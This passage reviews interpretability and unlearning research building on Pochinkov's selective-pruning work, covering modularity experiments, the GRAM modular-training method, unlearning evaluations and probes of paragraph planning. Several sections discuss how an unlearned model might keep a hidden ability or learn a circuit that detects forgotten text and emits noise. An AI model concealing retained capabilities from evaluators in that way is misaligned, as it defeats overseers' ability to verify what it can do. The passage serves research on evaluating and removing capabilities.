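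He supported the second explanation by pointing out that two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. He wrote that in 2,048 dimensions, over 87% of cosine similarities would be within 0.001 of zero, and over 99.995% within 0.005. Since vectors rarely line up by chance, he reasoned, training might tend to use the directions that the neurons already provide.

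Those percentages are wrong. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the density of the angle $\theta$ between two random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions as proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{n-2}$. Rewriting this in terms of the cosine, $x = \cos\theta$, gives

$$
p(x) \propto (1-x^2)^{(n-3)/2}
$$

Pochinkov used $(1-|x|)^{n-2}$, which peaks much more sharply at zero and yields his 87%. With the correct formula, the standard deviation of the cosine is $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or about 0.022, consistent with the rule in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) that the standard deviation shrinks as one over the square root of the dimension. Only about 3.6% of pairs have a cosine within 0.001 of zero, and about 18% have one within 0.005.

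The general point still holds after the correction, because 95% of pairs are within about two and a half degrees of a right angle. But it does not support the argument. Rotating every vector in a space leaves the angles between them unchanged, so random vectors are just as close to perpendicular whatever axes one chooses. If anything, the point counts against the argument, because a feature pointing in a random direction would also be nearly perpendicular to every neuron's axis, and therefore spread thinly over all the neurons.

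His remark about weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, is sounder. L1 weight decay penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours solutions aligned with the axes. L2 penalises the sum of their squares, which rotation doesn't change, and Pochinkov noted that developers seem to prefer L2.

The pruning result is also weak evidence that neurons are good units for finding skills. If skills in attention were aligned with neurons, rotating the neurons should have clearly harmed the pruning, but it did very little harm. Singular value decomposition picks out the directions that a head's weights amplify most, and these need not be related to the difference between code and prose. The neurons and the rotated directions may therefore be about equally poor units for finding a skill. A better test would compare the neurons with many random rotations and with directions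 chosen to distinguish the two datasets.

### Related subjects in Mistral 7B

Separating one skill from everything else reveals little about how skills relate to one another. *Modularity in Transformers* studied those relationships in Mistral 7B and in a vision transformer, which applies the same architecture to images. For each subject, the experimenters pruned neurons until accuracy on it had dropped by a set amount. They then checked how much the pruning hurt accuracy on other subjects, and how much the sets of neurons pruned for different subjects overlapped.

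Some of the damage was in the intended subject. Deleting the neurons for PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, reduced Mistral's score on professional medicine questions to 65% of the original. The test used exam questions rather than research papers, so the pruning seems to have affected some medical knowledge, not just the style of a journal article.

It is harder to explain why pruning for PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, hurt accuracy on EuroParl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, more than pruning for EuroParl did. The first left EuroParl accuracy at 44% of its original level, and the second left it at 78%. One possible reason is language, since EuroParl is multilingual and philosophers also publish in languages other than English. Another is that pruning continued until accuracy on the target dataset fell by a set amount. If accuracy on philosophy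 is hard to reduce, reaching that drop would take more deletions, which could harm EuroParl accuracy more than a short round of pruning aimed at EuroParl.

Abstract algebra rose to 118% of its original score after one of the deletions, but the score was so close to guessing that the change is well within chance. It is therefore weak evidence that removing another subject improved the model's mathematics. The algebra scores move in steps of about one twenty-eighth of the original, so the intact model probably answered 28 questions correctly, and 118% would be five more. MMLU has 100 abstract algebra questions with four options each, so guessing would get about 25 right.

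*Modularity in Transformers* also compared the chosen neurons with groups found by MoEfication, a method for saving computation that divides the neurons in each feed-forward layer into groups likely to be active on the same inputs. MoEfication doesn't use subject labels, so a match with the pruned neurons would be partly independent evidence of modules. The match was stronger in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. However, each group stays within one layer, so MoEfication can't find a module that spans several. In *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a method that groups neurons from across the whole model, also without labels.

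Similar subjects tended to share more neurons. The researchers also found that the patterns of neuron importance persisted to some extent in networks with random weights. They took this as a sign that training refines an inherent structure.

A simpler reading is that much of the structure comes from the data. Two medical texts share many words, so even an untrained network turns them into similar vectors, which activate many of the same neurons. Only overlap beyond that found in an untrained network can count as evidence that training assigned particular neurons to particular subjects. This objection does not apply to the drop in performance on medical questions, because an untrained network has no medical knowledge that pruning could remove.

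## Responses and later tests of the idea

The March 2023 post received about 99 points and three comments on LessWrong. One comment was an automated GPT-4 summary, which someone posted as an experiment. It mentioned the small number of datasets and the limits of next-token prediction as a measure. The summary listed no factual mistakes, although Pochinkov's percentages for random vectors were wrong.

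The most substantive comment came from a reader who had tried to separate skills in transformers the year before, using toxic internet comments and Wikipedia entries, and had little success. The reader blamed less thorough work, smaller models and a more entangled pair of skills. Pochinkov and Schoots later did better with toxicity in larger models, so model size may well have been part of the problem.

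The reader also had a hunch that if the loss (the quantity that training reduces) weakly favoured modular skills, models might become much more modular while staying almost as capable. Researchers have since tried two versions of this idea.

### Training models to be modular

Schoots took part in the more literal attempt. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into clusters and measured how much of the total squared weight lay within clusters:

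$$
C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}
$$

With $k$ equal clusters, a random grouping scores about $1/k$. Ordinary training hardly beats that: the best two-way split of a layer in an image classifier scored 0.6, against 0.5 for chance. Golechha and colleagues then added the score to the training objective,

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} - \lambda C
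$$

so that a network lowers its loss by predicting well and also by weakening the connections between clusters. They used four clusters and assigned neurons to them arbitrarily, since a cleverer starting assignment made no lasting difference.

The researchers trained small image classifiers and a one-layer transformer for modular addition, and fine-tuned the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. The addition model solved its task perfectly with every component fully split into clusters. To see what the clusters did, the researchers switched them off one at a time, or left only one on.

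In the modular classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the ordinary classifier specialised too. Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, showed hardly any specialisation by type of question with or without the extra loss, and the modular version performed worse. In the modular version of GPT-2, usually only one or two clusters could get a given prediction right alone, while in the ordinary version three or four often could. The modular version was therefore less redundant, but this does not amount to specialisation by subject.

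The clearest gain was in circuit size. A circuit is the part of the network left after removing every connection that isn't needed to identify a given label. Circuits in the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had 61% more parameters on average than those in the modular one. The loss penalised only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so setting those to zero can't alone explain the difference. However, Golechha and colleagues measured circuits only in image classifiers, because the procedure takes a lot of computation.

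They suggest that their clusters may be at the wrong level of granularity. A simpler difficulty is that the loss doesn't refer to skills, so a network can satisfy it even if every cluster handles part of every task. The reader had asked for a loss that favoured modularity *of skills*, which probably requires training the network on text labelled by skill.

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, did this in work with Anthropic that they published in July 2026. Their method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. They widen each feed-forward layer with several small modules, one for each specialised subject, beside a large core that is always on. During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts run and which parts learn:

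- On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
- On general text, the core always learns. Occasionally a randomly chosen module is switched on and learns too, so that the core works well with or without modules.

Deleting the virology module after training should remove most of what the model learned specifically from virology text. The main experiment involved training a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

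Roland and colleagues score models by compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and find the point in its training at which it predicted a subject as well as the model under test. A ratio of 0.8 means that the tested model matches the ordinary one after 80% of its training. The natural comparison is data filtering, which means training a separate model from scratch without the unwanted text. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, with four topics as the specialised subjects, the ratios were:

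| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning after training) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A ratio of 0.77 on removed topics is close to the 0.78 of models that never saw those topics, so it doesn't mean the removal failed, since predicting a story about aliens mostly requires ordinary English. The same applies to selective pruning. Pochinkov's scale treats zero accuracy on code as perfect removal, but a model that had never seen code would still predict some of it correctly, so zero is too strict a target.

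How much GRAM weakens other abilities depends on how strictly the core is shielded from specialised text. When the core never learned from this text, its ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. When it always learned from it, these rose to 0.97 and 0.89. Better isolation therefore reduces general performance, though only slightly at moderate settings. Switching on a module also cut the core's general ratio from 0.98 to 0.87 if the core had never trained with one on.

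An experiment in which half the training text had no labels gave the result closest to the reader's hunch. Filtering and a rival method had to treat the unlabelled text as general, and their ratio on removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every module switched on, and its ratio was 0.60. Roland and colleagues think that once labelled examples have made a module specialise, it also absorbs most of the learning from similar unlabelled text. They have not tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, partial guidance may be enough to produce modules.

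Roland and colleagues also trained models of up to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind that of the ordinary model, though larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. Filtered models followed the same trend, so it isn't evidence for Pochinkov's suspicion that larger networks organise themselves into modules. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models, and nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

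### Whether a pruned ability is gone or hidden

Deleting neurons can stop a model from using an ability without removing everything the ability depends on. Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesised that methods like theirs were more likely to eradicate a behaviour than other ways of controlling a model, which may only hide it. They suggested testing this by measuring how much retraining it takes to restore the ability, but did not do so, saying that retraining language models was too costly. Their other evidence is mixed, since accuracy on code sometimes rose again partway through pruning, without any retraining.

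In October 2023, Pochinkov suggested using methods from machine unlearning to test claims that a particular part of a network is responsible for a task. Interpretability researchers often make such claims but have few agreed ways to check them. If a claim is right, removing that part should destroy the network's ability to do the task and leave its other abilities intact. Machine unlearning researchers already have measures for both effects.

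Of these measures, Pochinkov considered accuracy on the forgotten and retained tasks the minimum. He thought relearning time was reasonable but sometimes took a lot of compute. A stricter version, the anamnesis index, compares the pruned model's relearning time with that of a model trained from scratch without the forgotten data. If the pruned model needs 10 steps and the fresh one 100, the pruned model probably kept much of the ability. If the pruned model takes much longer than the fresh one, that is suspicious too, because it suggests that the procedure has trained the model to resist the task. Pochinkov judged that this index takes too much compute for language models, since it requires training the second model.

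He was more hopeful about activation distance, which in its original form measures how far the unlearned model's predicted probabilities on the forgotten data are from those of a retrained model. He proposed variants that would avoid the retraining. He also warned against treating random output as success, because the model might still have the old ability and have gained a circuit that detects the forgotten text and adds noise.

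One commenter objected that these tests only check whether a method can delete randomly drawn samples or one whole class, and that data chosen or manipulated by an adversary is a harder case. The commenter cited their own paper, which uses a theorem and experiments to show that a method can pass the easier test but fail the harder one. The objection applies to selective pruning, which scores neurons by their average activity on a sample of GitHub code. Neurons that matter only for unusual code would barely affect that average, and the accuracy test uses the same sort of code.

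Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on relearning tests in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showing that a test can itself teach the model what it is supposed to detect. They turned facts about 200 invented authors into multiple-choice questions, trained the language model Phi-1.5 on some of them and tested it on the rest. Phi-1.5 was released before this set of facts existed, and the held-out questions concerned different people from the training questions, yet its accuracy on them rose significantly. The model must have picked up regularities in how the questions were written. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, an evaluator might have wrongly concluded that it had retained the facts.

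Feng and colleagues also found that results depended on how the model had to answer. One evaluation seemed to restore nearly all of a model's lost accuracy when they took its most probable answer letter, but made little difference when the model had to write out its answer. They conclude that current tests can both overstate and understate how well unlearning has worked, and recommend that evaluators give models as little new information as possible and test them on the kinds of task people will use them for.

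Retraining a model to test for a hidden ability can also teach it that ability. Comparing it with a model that never had the ability helps with this problem, because the same retraining would teach both. The last column of the table above allows this comparison. Brief retraining raised the filtered models to 0.87 on topics they had never seen, so GRAM's 0.86 is not a sign of hidden knowledge, but MaxEnt's 0.98 is. Nobody has made this comparison for selective pruning, so Pochinkov and Schoots's hypothesis remains untested.

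### Whether skills have a location

All pruning of this kind assumes that a skill depends on some neurons much more than on others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Eric Michaud, Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark examined that assumption while looking for ways to turn general models into small, specialised ones.

The researchers began with toy networks that had to report whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string was odd or even. Each network learned two families of these problems, with no positions in common. The researchers pruned the neurons that mattered least to one family, then trained the network for 1,000 more steps, too few to learn a hard problem from scratch. This often recovered some performance on the family they had meant to remove, so part of the mechanism for it must have survived the pruning. The result varied with the network's random starting point,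 and in some networks pruning separated the two families cleanly.

The researchers trained the model further on the wanted family alone, with a penalty that pushes the weights of whole neurons towards zero. They could then prune more heavily, and no longer recovered the other family at any level of pruning. The penalty worked because the training data specified which skill to keep.

The researchers then pruned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise it in Python. Pruning quickly made its predictions worse, but a little more training on Python restored them. For a given size and amount of data, this worked better than training a small model from scratch or to imitate a larger one, which makes pruning a promising way to create narrow models. Surprisingly, after moderate retraining, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important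 for Python. The researchers found no sign of a distinct set of "Python" neurons.

This counts against Pochinkov's view, but less than it may seem. He compared each neuron's activity on two kinds of text, whereas Michaud's team scored importance for Python only. They also compared the models after retraining, which can make up for bad choices of what to delete, and did not measure the effect on other abilities. Pochinkov had also found Python hard to separate, especially in small models.

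*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that as few as five attention heads out of more than a thousand can be critical for mathematics. Disabling those five makes a model's mathematical performance collapse, but the model still answers general knowledge questions and writes fluently. This is hard to reconcile with Pochinkov's view that attention heads are mostly task-general, and with the weak results he and Schoots got from deleting whole heads. However, the tasks differ. Solving a problem may require every step to work, so a few broken heads could ruin it, while predicting the next token of a program is often easy. Five heads can also be indispensable for mathematics without containing most of the model's mathematical knowledge.

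### From goals to plans

Pochinkov later returned to the question of goals by asking how far ahead a model represents what it will write. He distinguished two ways a model might steer towards an outcome. In explicit steering, the model represents the later state it is heading for and should return to its course after a disturbance. In implicit steering, it follows well-learned rules from one step to the next, and a disturbance may lead it to a different outcome.

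In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to read a model's next paragraph from its activations before the model began writing it. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 3B and took the residual stream activations at the blank line between paragraphs. One decoder copied these activations into the same model with an otherwise empty context and let it continue writing. The other used a trained linear map to convert them into a vector that a separate program could turn into text.

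To put the results on a meaningful scale, they also gave the model an empty context plus the first few tokens of the real paragraph. They then measured how similar each attempt was to the original:

| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty context | 0.20 |
| Copied activations | 0.43 |
| First five real tokens | 0.50 |
| Trained linear map | 0.55 |
| Full original context | 0.82 |

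The activations thus carried about as much information about the coming paragraph as roughly five of its tokens. The linear map's paragraphs were in a field related to the original's, or closer, 76% of the time, but only 3% shared moderately specific details with the original, compared with 15% for copied activations.

Pochinkov and colleagues had less success decoding an outline of the whole response from the activations just after the prompt. They recovered the general subject in just over half of cases, but little detail. Even recovering the subject is weak evidence of a plan, because the prompt had already named the topics to cover.

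They also tested when information about the next paragraph appears, using the larger Gemma 2 9B and prompts that asked for two paragraphs on different topics. The average similarity between the decoded text and the second paragraph was 0.12 just before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The prompt specified the second topic from the start, but the decoder found little trace of it before the break. The information could still have been spread across earlier tokens, where this method would miss it.

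Pochinkov concluded that the evidence for explicit planning in the 3-billion-parameter model was weak and the evidence for implicit steering was relatively strong. Decoding a topic does not prove that the model uses that information, and a topic for the next paragraph is very different from a goal. The experiments did not identify any component that holds a goal, which would be necessary to replace the goal.
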